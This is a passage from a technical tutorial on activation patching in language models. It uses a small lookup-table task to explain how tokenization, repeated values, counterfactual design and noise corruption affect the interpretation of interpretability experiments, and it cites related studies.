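Averaging over words of different lengths makes the heatmap harder to read. Suppose half of the column names have two subwords and half have three. In layer 8, a patch at the last subword restores the answer completely, and a patch at any other subword does nothing. If the researcher aligns the names at their first subwords, the last subword is in column 2 of the heatmap for half the prompts and in column 3 for the rest. The average shows an effect of 0.5 in both columns, although no prompt has an effect of 0.5.

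Aligning the names at their last subwords fixes this but not the difference in depth. In Llama 2 7B, two-token words reach the 80% mark at layer 2 and three-token words at layer 5. The average over both rises gradually between these layers, so a mixture of two faster processes can look like one slow process.

Researchers can also add up the scores of all positions, which removes the need to line them up. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found two problems with this when they ranked the connections between components of GPT-2 small on the task about John and Mary:

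- **Effects cancel.** A connection can help the answer at one position and hurt it at another, so its total is near zero. When they summed absolute values instead, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed. Using the same method on different samples of the data changed only 3.9%.
- **Small effects add up.** A connection with a weak effect at many positions can outrank one with a strong effect at a single position. Counting only each connection's strongest position changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

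The size of the cancellation depends on the task and the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined five models on prompts with a repeated prefix and found that 7% to 13% of the total effect cancelled across positions. Even where little cancels, a sum over positions can't show how information moves from one subword to another.

### A column header of two tokens

Suppose the three columns of the table are now called HIV, SIV and HPV, and the tokenizer splits them into H + IV, S + IV and H + PV. The row DNA still contains 9, 1 and 6.

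Take (DNA, SIV) as the clean prompt, with the answer 1, and (DNA, HIV) as the counterfactual, with the answer 9. The prompts have equal length and differ only in the first subword of the column name. If the model assembles these names as Llama 2 7B assembles the words in Busigin and Pinter's study, copying clean activations into the counterfactual run should have roughly these effects:

| Position of the patch | Before layer 1 | After the name is assembled | In the last layers |
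|---|---|---|---|
| First subword (S or H) | Restores 1 | Little effect | No effect |
| Second subword (IV) | Little effect | Restores 1 | Little effect |
| End of the prompt | No effect | No effect at first | Restores 1 |

IV is the same in both questions, so only S and H distinguish them. But a researcher who starts patching at layer 5 would see the effect only at IV and might wrongly conclude that IV identifies the column.

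The prompts for (DNA, HIV) and (DNA, HPV) also differ only in the column name, but this time in its second subword. They are identical up to and including the H, so patching the first subword has no effect. This pair and the previous one therefore give different heatmaps for the same kind of question, and averaging them would make each subword seem to matter about half as much as it does.

If both subwords differ, patching one of them can produce a third word. Suppose the clean question is (DNA, SIV), with the answer 1, and the counterfactual is (DNA, HPV), with the answer 6. Copying only the second subword before the first layer turns H + PV into H + IV. The question is now about HIV, and a model that works correctly answers 9. This lowers the logit of 6 without raising that of 1. If the two logits end up equal, the logit differences from the first example again give an effect score of 0.6,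 although the model has looked up a column that was in neither question. Copying only the first subword gives S + PV. The table has no SPV column, so there is no correct answer to compare with.

Patching in later layers can leave the second position with a mixture of the two words. Once the heads at PV have read the H, replacing the vector at H with the one for S doesn't change what they have already added, but heads in the next layers may still read some of the S. The patched runs of Busigin and Pinter show such an intermediate state on average, with a similarity to the donor word of 0.69, about halfway between failure and success. The model's most likely next token matched that of the donor word in 27.6% of the patched runs, compared with 3.5% before the patch and 60.4% in the donor runs.

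*Patchscopes* (2024) gives a more readable example of a name the model has only partly processed. The experiment copied the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a prompt for a description. Vicuna 13B described a country with vectors from layers 1 to 3 and the title of princess with vectors from layers 4 and 5. It first described Diana with the vector from layer 6.

In the table task, the model must match the name in the question with a name in the header row. An incomplete representation of HIV could match SIV about as well, because both names contain IV. A low effect score would then mean only that the patch had produced an unclear column name, not that the patched position is unimportant. Patching both subwords together avoids this problem, but the score then combines the effects of the two positions.

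### Models often cope with unusual splits

A tokenizer always splits a given word in the same context in the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows other splits. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave models such unusual splits on 20 benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept the following share of their normal performance:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
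|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These models had all received instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests. Base models, which lack this training, wrote garbled text when their input was split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues found signs that base models recover much of the meaning but treat the splits as spelling mistakes and imitate them. Researchers who patch base models such as GPT-2 therefore can't rely on results from instruction-tuned models.

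How well a model handles non-standard splits also depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that random splits reduced performance by an average of 23.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. Finer splits generally reduced performance more, and performance in English was comparatively stable.

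In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models process words split into single characters. They compared each model's internal vectors with its token embeddings and counted how many of the original tokens they could recover. At the best layer, they recovered about 96% for Gemma 2 9B, 51% to 55% for Qwen2.5 7B and 56% to 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. The Qwen model still lost much less accuracy than the Llama model, so the share of recovered tokens doesn't predict how much accuracy different model families lose.

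Two interventions showed that the models use the recovered words. Removing the vector component that matches the original token lowered accuracy. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers reduced the number of recovered words. Both interventions lowered accuracy most when they started in early layers.

Even when a model answers correctly after a word is split, attributions may not be clean, because they depend on the route the information takes to the answer. If a researcher splits DNA into D and NA, the model may give the same answer as before, but it first has to move information from D to NA. A model that moves all of it within a few layers will answer well, but patching D after those layers will have no effect.

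The split can also change the model's answer. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. The model got 36.5% right with digits grouped in threes from the left, as usual, and 70.2% with digits grouped in threes from the right.

A model can also misread individual words without lowering its benchmark score, because the rest of the question often gives it enough context to answer correctly. A table lookup lacks this redundancy, so misreading a single column name can send the model to the wrong cell.

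## Why every value in the prompt should be unique

If a model reads the wrong cell, you can detect the mistake from its answer only if that cell's value differs from the correct one. When two places in a prompt hold the same token by chance, which is called accidental equality, you can't tell from the answer which one the model read. A table filled with random digits almost always contains such duplicates.

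### An undefined score and a hidden source

The effect score is undefined when the two cells in a comparison, such as (DNA, FBI) and (DNA, CEO), hold the same digit. Researchers usually notice this because one undefined score makes the average over all prompts undefined. They can then discard the pair.

A repeat elsewhere in the table is harder to notice. Suppose (USB, CEO) holds 1 instead of 2:

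| | NBA | FBI | CEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB | 4 | 7 | **1** |
| DNA | 9 | **1** | 6 |
| GPS | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The clean answer is still 1 and the counterfactual answer is still 6, so the effect score is well defined. Suppose a researcher patches a clean activation into the counterfactual run, where the query is (DNA, CEO), and the model answers 1. The patch may have restored the column, so that the model reads (DNA, FBI), or disturbed the row, so that it reads (USB, CEO). Both give a high effect score. If (USB, CEO) still held its original 2, a disturbed row would have produced the answer 2, and the researcher could have told the two cases apart.

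Repeated values also inflate accuracy. If the cells hold independent random digits, a wrong cell contains the right digit 10% of the time. A model that finds the right cell in 80% of prompts and reads a random wrong one in the rest would score 82%. Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly doesn't remove these lucky cases.

### How often random values repeat

Suppose a program fills the nine cells independently with digits from 0 to 9. The probability that all nine differ is

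(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / 10⁹ = 0.36%.

For n cells and k possible values, the probability that the clean answer also stands in another cell is

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹.

With nine cells and ten digits, this probability is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The table compares this case with a much larger table and a much larger set of values.

| | 9 cells, 10 values | 400 cells, 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|
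| All cells differ | 0.36% | Practically 0% |
| Two given cells match | 10% | 0.1% |
| The clean answer recurs elsewhere | 57% | 33% |

Discarding the pairs whose two answers match solves little, because in each remaining pair, at least one answer also appears in the other seven cells with probability 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%.

Using a larger set of values reduces repeats only slowly. The second column of the table roughly describes Zhang and colleagues' largest tables, which are 20 by 20, if they contained numbers from 0 to 999. Reducing the 33% in that column to 1% would take about 40,000 different values.

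Researchers should therefore draw values without replacement, removing each value from the pool after using it. They could instead draw each value independently and keep only the tables without repeats, but for nine digits the program would discard about 275 tables for each one it kept.

There are only ten single digits, so tables with more than ten cells need other values. Zhang and colleagues use words from 83 categories, such as fabrics and gemstones, with one category per column and no word in more than one category. This prevents repeats between columns, but avoiding repeats within a column still requires drawing its words without replacement.

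### Heads that respond to repeated tokens

A repeated token can also change what the model computes. In the circuit for the sentences about John and Mary, Wang and colleagues found duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second John to the first. These heads write the first John's position into the vector at the second John, and later heads use that information to steer the output away from John. The duplicate-token heads also attended strongly to earlier occurrences of the current token in sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on names or grammar.

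Induction heads continue a repetition. If the token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now occurs again, an induction head raises the logit of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour:

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at B records that A came before it.
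2. When A occurs again, the induction head searches for a position with this record. It finds B, attends to it and raises its logit.

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads promote "sat" because it followed "cat" earlier. They can do this with any pair of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences.

In a table, a repeated digit can create such a pattern by accident. Suppose (GPS, FBI) holds 1 instead of 8, so that row DNA reads 9 | 1 | 6 and row GPS reads 3 | 1 | 5. Ignoring spaces, both rows contain the tokens "1 |", and in row DNA they are followed by 6. At the same bar in row GPS, an induction head may bring in information about that 6, although the next cell holds 5. If the table comes before the question, this happens identically in the clean and counterfactual runs, so no patch at a table position can reveal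 it. When every digit is unique, no combination of a digit and a bar repeats, even though the bars do.

Duplicate-token heads cause a different problem because they mainly pass on the earlier token's position. Wang and colleagues tested this for duplicate-token and induction heads together. They patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences and compared the drop in logit difference with the drop from patching the later heads that use the signal. Altering the position information produced at least 88% of that drop, while changing the repeated name but keeping its positions produced less than 8%. In a lookup experiment, the researcher wants to trace cell positions, among other things, and a repeated digit could add one cell's position to the vector at another.

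Wang and colleagues also measured how much an extra repeat can affect GPT-2 small's predictions. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference between Mary and John fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the logit difference was 3.64, so the extra length wasn't the cause. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that when both names are repeated, two duplicate-token heads attend equally to the first mention of each name.

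It is hard to predict whether a repeated digit will make an answer more or less likely. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the task about John and Mary with a task about the colours of objects. The duplication signal determines which token later heads ignore in the first task and which token they copy in the second.

Later work supports this account of the two kinds of head. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split the weight matrices of GPT-2 small into simple components without using labels from the earlier circuit. They recovered a component for duplicate names and one for induction, both of which feed into a head that steers the output away from the repeated name.

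Larger models also have induction heads. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in these models but the principle is the same. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that induction heads in Llama 2 7B attend selectively to a repeated item in a sentence. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that language models can no longer copy text word for word when researchers switch off these heads. It also describes concept induction heads, which copy meanings and matter for tasks such as translation. Different tokens with similar meanings, such as the digit 7 and the word "seven" or the headers US and USA, could therefore still activate heads that match by meaning.

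None of these studies measured the effect of a repeated value in a lookup table, so the size of that effect is unknown. Using unique values avoids the problem and takes little effort.

### Headers and worked examples

The question must repeat a row name and a column name from the table because the model finds the cell by matching them. Other repetitions are avoidable.

All row and column names should be unique. If the table had both a row and a column called DNA, the DNA in the question would match two places. Names that share a subword, such as HIV and SIV, have a milder form of the same problem.

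Values should also differ from headers. In a table with columns named 1, 2 and 3, the answer 2 could come from a cell or from the column name. Zhang and colleagues count copied headers as separate types of error, which is possible only if no cell contains the same word as a header.

Many prompts begin with a worked example (a small table, a question and its answer) that shows the model the expected format. Suppose the example ends with "column FBI: 1", and the clean question also asks for column FBI. At the final colon, an induction head can match "FBI:" to the example and raise the logit of 1 without using the main table. In the counterfactual run, which asks for CEO, only the colon matches, so the head probably contributes less. Patching this head would produce an effect unrelated to the lookup.

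Using different names in the example removes this difference between the runs, although the colon still matches in both. The head then raises the logit of the example's answer by about the same amount in each run, so the increase cancels out in the effect score. But if the example's answer is also 1, this increase could make the model answer 1 for the wrong reason, so the example should have its own values too.

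Digits make it hard to give the example its own values, since a main table of nine cells leaves only one digit for the example. Researchers can use a smaller main table or fill the example with words. In a sample prompt from Zhang and colleagues, the example is a question about Nike's category in a table of three brands, and the main table lists job roles with columns such as fabric and gemstone. The two tables share no names or values.

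### What a wrong answer shows

When every value is unique, a wrong answer also carries information. In the original table, the possible answers to (DNA, FBI) are:

| Answer | Where it stands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row DNA, column FBI | Correct |
| 9 or 6 | Row DNA, another column | Column error |
| 7 or 8 | Column FBI, another row | Row error |
| 2, 3, 4 or 5 | Another row and another column | Both wrong |
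| 0 | Not in the table | No cell matches |

A model that picked one of the eight wrong cells at random would make column errors 25% of the time, row errors 25%, and errors in both 50%. If most of a model's mistakes are column errors, it tends to find the right row but pick the wrong column. If 9 also appeared in column FBI, the answer 9 could be either kind of error.

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, used this method to study how the written form of a table affects lookup. They created tables of 256 cells with unique values, in five shapes from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. They wrote each table in two ways:

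- **Row by row:** the column names appear once at the top, followed by the values of each row.
- **Column by column:** each column's name stands directly before its values.

Each question gave a value from one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row, like asking for the salary of the employee called Bob. Ma and colleagues tested 300 tables per shape, each in both forms, on three small models. The table shows column-by-column accuracy minus row-by-row accuracy, in percentage points.

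| Model | 64 rows × 4 columns | 16 × 16 | 4 rows × 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

Writing the table row by row worked much better for tall tables, and column by column for wide ones. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why, but the wrong answers help. These are the results for Qwen2.5 Coder 3B in the least favourable form for each shape:

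| | 4 rows × 64 columns, row by row | 64 rows × 4 columns, column by column |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cell | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Correct row, including correct cells | 69.0% | 7.0% |
| Correct column, including correct cells | 4.0% | 77.0% |

In the wide table, 66.3% of all answers were column errors (69.0 − 2.7) and 1.3% were row errors. In the tall table, 70.3% were row errors and 0.3% were column errors. A random cell of the wide table would be in the correct row 25% of the time and in the correct column 1.6% of the time. The model was therefore far better than chance at finding the correct row but only slightly better at finding the correct column.

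Ma and colleagues conclude that models more reliably preserve relations between items that are close together in the text. A further experiment that varied the numbers of rows and columns separately supports this. In the row-by-row form, doubling the number of columns multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.41, while doubling the number of rows multiplied them by 0.80. In the column-by-column form, the factors were 0.71 for columns and 0.41 for rows.

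The study measures only behaviour, not internal mechanisms. Its values are six-digit numbers, which Qwen's tokenizer splits into six tokens each, so a patching experiment on the same tables couldn't score an answer with one logit. But long numbers rarely repeat by chance, so a set of 256 random six-digit numbers would contain a repeat only about 4% of the time.

Ma and colleagues had to exclude another test because its prompts repeated a value. The value that identified each row appeared beside every cell in that row, where it acted as a row label, so the model no longer had to infer which values belonged together.

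Unique values make the results of a patch easier to interpret in the same way. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models retrieve facts from lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". The original prompt asks what Tim loves. The counterfactual prompt pairs some of the names and foods differently, places Ann second with pie, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the residual vector at the last position from the counterfactual run into the original run, at a layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer then depends on what the vector contains:

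| Information in the copied vector | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|
| The position of the fact (second) | jam |
| The name Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the word pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

If Ann and Joe both loved jam, the researchers wouldn't be able to tell whether the model had used the position or the name. With lists of 20 facts, they found that Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on position for the first and last facts, but position alone explained only about 20% of its answers for facts in the middle. Because pie is also the answer to the counterfactual question, the vector could still contain either a pointer or the finished answer, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a further experiment to separate the two.

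### When duplicates are useful

One drawback of unique values is that a model can succeed by matching names alone. If every row has a different name, a representation of the name DNA and a representation of the second row lead to the same cell. A researcher needs two rows with the same name to tell these representations apart.

Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, ran such a test. Their prompts contain a table of records about people. The question asks for one of four fields, such as job or city, from the first or last record. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first selects a record and then loads the requested field from it.

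Chen and colleagues first tested this with unique names. The correct answer was Alice's job in the donor run and Bob's city in the recipient run, whose table had different values. They copied the donor's activation from after the selection step into the recipient run. If the activation contained the donor's answer, the recipient would output "doctor". If it contained both the person and the field, the recipient would output "lawyer", Alice's job in the recipient's table. If it contained only the selected record, the recipient would output "Lima", Alice's city in the recipient's table.

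Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 4 12B gave the answer expected for the selected record in all cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 83.3%. The copied activation therefore identifies the record without carrying over the requested field, but it could do this simply by containing the name Alice.

In the second test, two records had the same name. Chen and colleagues read and wrote the record reference using a mapping fitted only on questions about cities in tables with unique names. The mapping selected the correct record with a score of 0.912 in Qwen and 0.963 in Gemma. Text that gave only the name scored about 0.50, as expected from guessing. The reference must therefore contain something besides the name. The record's place in the table is an obvious candidate, since the questions select the first or last record, but the scores alone don't establish this.

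The models also used the same reference to retrieve jobs, ages and values that Chen and colleagues had not included when fitting the mapping, with scores from 0.787 to 0.975. The reference therefore doesn't seem to contain the requested value itself.

The running example allows a similar test. If a researcher renames row USB to DNA, the table has two rows called DNA, with 7 and 1 in column FBI. The researcher can then ask for the FBI value in the first or second DNA row. A model that uses only the name would be right about half the time. The two values must still differ, or the answer wouldn't show which row the model selected.

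In other tasks, the repeated value is the answer. Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 Coder 3B four labelled groups of numbers, with exactly one number in common between every pair of groups, and asked for the number that two of the groups shared. With eight numbers per group, accuracy was 36% when each group stood together and 24% when the groups were fully interleaved. With 16 numbers per group, interleaving reduced accuracy from 33% to 11%. This task needs duplicates, but Ma and colleagues still controlled where the duplicates occurred so that every question had exactly one correct answer.

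## Counterfactuals that change only the queried row or column

When every value in a table is unique, the answer after a patch shows which cell it came from, but not how the model chose that cell. What we can learn from a patch about that choice depends on how the two prompts differ. The simplest design keeps the table the same and changes only the row or only the column in the question.

### What the two prompts share cancels out

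A component's output at the end of the prompt can depend on the queried row, on the queried column, and on the combination of the two, which determines the cell and its digit. For a fixed table, we can write the output as a sum:

output = f(row) + g(column) + h(row, column)

Copying the output from the clean run, (DNA, FBI), into the column counterfactual, (DNA, CEO), changes it by

g(FBI) − g(CEO) + h(DNA, FBI) − h(DNA, CEO).

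The term f(DNA) is the same in both runs, so it cancels. A head that represents only the row has no effect in this comparison, even if the model can't find the cell without it. In the row counterfactual, (GPS, FBI), the term g(FBI) cancels instead. In the joint counterfactual, (GPS, CEO), all three terms can differ. If later layers use the component's output, a researcher should see these effects:

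| The component represents | Column counterfactual | Row counterfactual | Joint counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the column | Effect | No effect | Effect |
| Only the row | No effect | Effect | Effect |
| The cell or its digit | Effect | Effect | Effect |

Running the row and column counterfactuals separately sorts the components into three groups, which a single score from the joint counterfactual can't do. Model errors also suggest testing the two separately, since the models Ma and colleagues studied often got the row right and the column wrong, or the reverse.

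The joint counterfactual is more useful if the researcher reads four logits instead of two. Copying an activation from (DNA, FBI) into (GPS, CEO) can lead to these answers:

- **5:** the patch changed neither the row nor the column.
- **6:** it changed only the row, so the model read (DNA, CEO).
- **8:** it changed only the column, so the model read (GPS, FBI).
- **1:** it changed both, or it brought the digit 1 with it.

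One pair of prompts shows only how the model distinguishes two particular names. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found heads in Pythia 2.8B that helped retrieve the city in a story only if it was a particular city, such as Cusco. A head could likewise respond to FBI but not to NBA. Researchers therefore need many tables and pairs of names, and should look at how much the effects vary as well as their average.

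### Replacing a word or adding noise

Another way to corrupt a prompt is to keep its words and add random noise to their embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Kevin Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 to find out where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a word with a similar one against adding Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was three times that of the embeddings.

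For factual recall, they used prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the subject. They then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they used replacements from 145 matched pairs of prompts. For every number of layers they tried restoring together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. A researcher who had used only noise would have seen much stronger evidence that these layers recall the fact. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the effects were more concentrated with replacements.

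The two methods also identified different heads in the task about John and Mary. With probability as the metric, replacement detected three of the four heads that steer GPT-2 small away from the repeated name, and noise detected two. Noise detected one of the two main duplicate-token heads, and replacement detected neither. Noise also made another duplicate-token head appear to hurt the answer, although earlier work had found it helpful.

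Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in the heads that copy the right name to the output. In clean prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to that name. After a replacement, the attention pattern was the same but with the two names swapped. After noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the outputs of the steering heads gave an effect score of 1.04 with replacement but only 0.49 with noise.

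Noise therefore seems both to remove information and to give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so a patch may have to repair damage unrelated to the question. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss results obtained with noise. They recommend replacing a word with a similar one, and using noise only when no similar word has the right number of tokens.

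In the table task, adding noise to FBI in the question produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any column. The corrupted prompt then has no correct answer, so the logit difference has no natural second term. Replacing FBI with CEO gives the model another question it can answer.

### Question before or after the table

In the running example, the question follows the table, so the causal mask makes the activations at table positions identical in both runs. Patching them must therefore give an effect score of 0. If the score differs from 0 by more than rounding error, the code has a mistake, such as misaligned positions.

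The same argument applies to the beginning of the question. In "Row DNA, column FBI:", the column counterfactual first differs at FBI, so the vector at DNA can't contain information about the queried column, and a patch there must also score 0. The row counterfactual already differs at DNA, so the vector at FBI can contain information about the row. Heatmaps for the two counterfactuals will therefore look different even if the model treats rows and columns alike. Researchers can check whether a difference comes from the word order by also asking the question as "Column FBI, row DNA:".

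If the question comes first, the vectors at the cells can depend on it, and patching them can have an effect. But this order also changes how the model finds the answer. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 70B a list of things and asked it to find, for example, the fruit. When the question came last, a small set of heads, which they call filter heads, selected the right item. At the end of the prompt, each head's query (the vector that determines where the head attends) represents the category to look for.

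Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the queries of 79 filter heads from a run that asked for a fruit into a run that asked for a vehicle. The model then chose the fruit from the second run's list. Across many such pairs of runs, this worked 86% of the time when the question came last and almost never when it came first.

They suspected that, with the question first, the model checks each item as it reads the list and marks the one that matches. To test this, they planted such a mark on the wrong item:

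1. They ran the same list with several different questions and stored the activations at each item.
2. In a new run, they replaced the activations at every item with stored ones. They chose these so that only one item had been the correct answer in the run its activations came from.
3. They also replaced the vectors at the last two tokens, at one layer, with those from a run with yet another question. The marked item was not the answer to this question or to the original one.

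When the question came first, the model chose the marked item if step 3 patched an early or middle layer. When the question came last, the planted activations had little influence, as expected, because step 2 then replaces each item's activations with identical ones.

The two mechanisms can be active together. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied queries from question-first runs into question-last runs, the queries still selected the intended item in 40% of cases. But a researcher who moves the question to the front in order to patch the cells is studying a partly different computation, so the results may not apply to the usual order.

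### Testing for address and content

A patch that changes the answer to (DNA, CEO) from 6 back to 1 may have transferred either the address of the cell containing 1 or the value 1 itself. Prompts that differ only in the question can't distinguish these two cases, because both runs have the same table and that address holds 1 in both.

The donor run therefore needs a different table as well as a different question. The smallest version uses two tables with the same row and column names but no values in common:

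| | Recipient run | Donor run |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| Row 2 | 3, 4 | 7, 8 |
| Question | Row 1, column 1 | Row 1, column 2 |
| Answer | 1 | 6 |

After the patch, each possible answer has a different meaning:

- **6:** the content moved, because the digit 6 occurs only in the donor's table.
- **2:** the address moved, and the model looked up row 1, column 2 in the recipient's table.
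- **1:** neither moved.

An answer of 3 or 4 would mean that the patch disturbed the row, since both questions ask for row 1.

The researcher has to read the logits of 1, 2 and 6 separately. Suppose the recipient run gives 1 a logit of 16 and 6 a logit of 8, and the donor run gives the reverse. The patch moves the address, so the model answers 2, the logit of 1 falls to 11, and the logit of 6 stays at 8. An effect score based only on 6 and 1 would be (−3 + 8) / (8 + 8) = 0.31. This looks like a partial transfer of the digit 6, although the logit of 6 hasn't changed.

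An answer of 1 can also be misleading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a pointer that leads to the answer token itself and fails if that token is missing from the recipient's prompt. A pointer to 6 would have no match in the recipient's table, so the model might still answer 1. The researcher can check this by repeating the test with 6 in place of the recipient's 4. A copied digit would produce 6 in both tests, but a pointer would produce it only in the second.

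### Request-patching

Variengien and Winsor ran this kind of test on 15 sets of retrieval tasks and 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt is a short story followed by a question about its city, its main character or the character's job. The donor and recipient runs have different stories and usually different questions. Every question applies to every story, so the donor's question always has an answer in the recipient's story.

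They copied the residual vector at the last position, one layer at a time. In Pythia 2.8B, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Answer after the patch | In the small tables |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | The recipient's own answer | 1 |
| 15 and 16 | The answer to the donor's question in the recipient's story | 2 |
| After 27 | The donor's own answer | 6 |

Variengien and Winsor call the middle case request-patching. With patching at these layers, the model answered the donor's question about the recipient's story as accurately as it normally answers such questions. The last position therefore represents what to look for before it represents the answer.

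The experiment covered all 106 combinations of model and task in which the model normally answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. In 98 of them, patching at the best layer gave the request-patching answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. The exceptions included a simple pattern-copying task in the larger models.

A patched run combines activations from two prompts, so it might work differently from any ordinary run. One check compared the patched run with an ordinary run on a prompt containing the recipient's story and the donor's question. In Pythia 2.8B, the attention patterns and direct effects of the later components differed by less than 12% between the two runs. The patch therefore seems to have triggered the usual retrieval process.

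The questions in these tasks specify only one attribute, such as the city, so the results don't establish whether the row and column specified in a cell lookup are both available at the same layer.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, separated address from content for groups of attention heads. Their prompts describe the contents of three boxes and a swap between two of them, and the model must name what one box now contains. In the example prompt, the boxes contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, in that order, and the correct answer after the swap is the sock.

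They copied only the heads' attention patterns, which determine the positions a head reads from, into the original run of Gemma 2 9B. They compared two kinds of donor prompt:

- **Different address:** the donor's answer stands where the rabbit stands in the original prompt. Patching one group of heads raised the logit of the rabbit by 6.79.
- **Different content:** the donor has other objects, but its answer stands in the same place as the sock. Patching the same heads raised the logit of the donor's object by only 0.26.

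The second number is small, as expected, because an attention pattern contains only weights on positions and not the objects themselves. The first number is more informative because it shows that these heads help determine which position the model reads.

### Separating position from name

An answer of 2 in the small tables shows that an address moved, but not what the address consists of. Both tables have the same headers in the same order, so "the second column" and "the column called FBI" refer to the same cell. To separate position from name, the researcher has to reorder the headers in one of the tables.

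*How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, a set of talk slides by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, gives a simple example. The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", and the counterfactual is "Joe loves tea, Ann loves pie". Both ask what Ann loves. If an activation patched in from the counterfactual run contains Ann's position there, which is second, the model should answer "jam". If it contains her name, the model should answer "ale", which is also its answer without the patch.

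Three columns and a different question in each run remove this ambiguity. Here each table has a single row:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Queried column | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | NBA: 4 | FBI: 5 | CEO: 6 | FBI | 5 |
| Recipient | FBI: 1 | CEO: 2 | NBA: 3 | NBA | 3 |

The model outputs 2 if the patch moves the position, 1 if it moves the name, and 5 if it moves the digit. If the patch has no effect, the output remains 3.

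Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used a design with two swaps. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice", which the model should continue with "friendly". In the experiments, the words were arbitrary tokens. This sequence is the donor in both stages:

| Stage | Recipient | Its correct answer | Answer if the patch works |
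|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap the pairs | Bob tall Alice friendly Alice | friendly | tall |
| 2. Swap the attributes | Alice tall Bob friendly Alice | tall | friendly |

In stage 1, Alice is friendly in both runs, but her pair comes first in the donor and second in the recipient. Patching a head that carries the pair's position makes the recipient read its own first pair, which gives "tall". The usual effect score would have a zero denominator because both runs have the same correct answer. Li and Webb instead measured how much the patch raised the logit of "tall" relative to "friendly".

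In stage 2, Alice's pair comes first in both runs, so the information about its position is the same. Only the attribute differs, so patching a head that carries it brings "friendly" into the recipient run.

In stage 1, the effect at the final position was concentrated in two heads in the first layer (layer 0). In stage 2, it was spread over heads in layers 2 to 6 and was strongest in layers 3 to 5. These models learned only this task, so these layer locations are weak evidence about a general language model. But the result shows that the two swaps can separate finding a pair from retrieving its attribute.

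Li and Webb applied the same principle to patterns such as ABA, in which the third token repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. They paired examples with different patterns but the same third token, so an effect of patching that position couldn't come from the token itself. They also saw an effect at the end of the prompt, but they didn't count it as clear evidence that the model represents the pattern, because the tokens there differed between the runs.

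### How models connect names with values

The idea that a model stores something like an address goes back to Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2024). They found that models connect a name with its attribute by adding a matching vector, called a binding ID, at both positions. Binding IDs taken from one task often worked in others.

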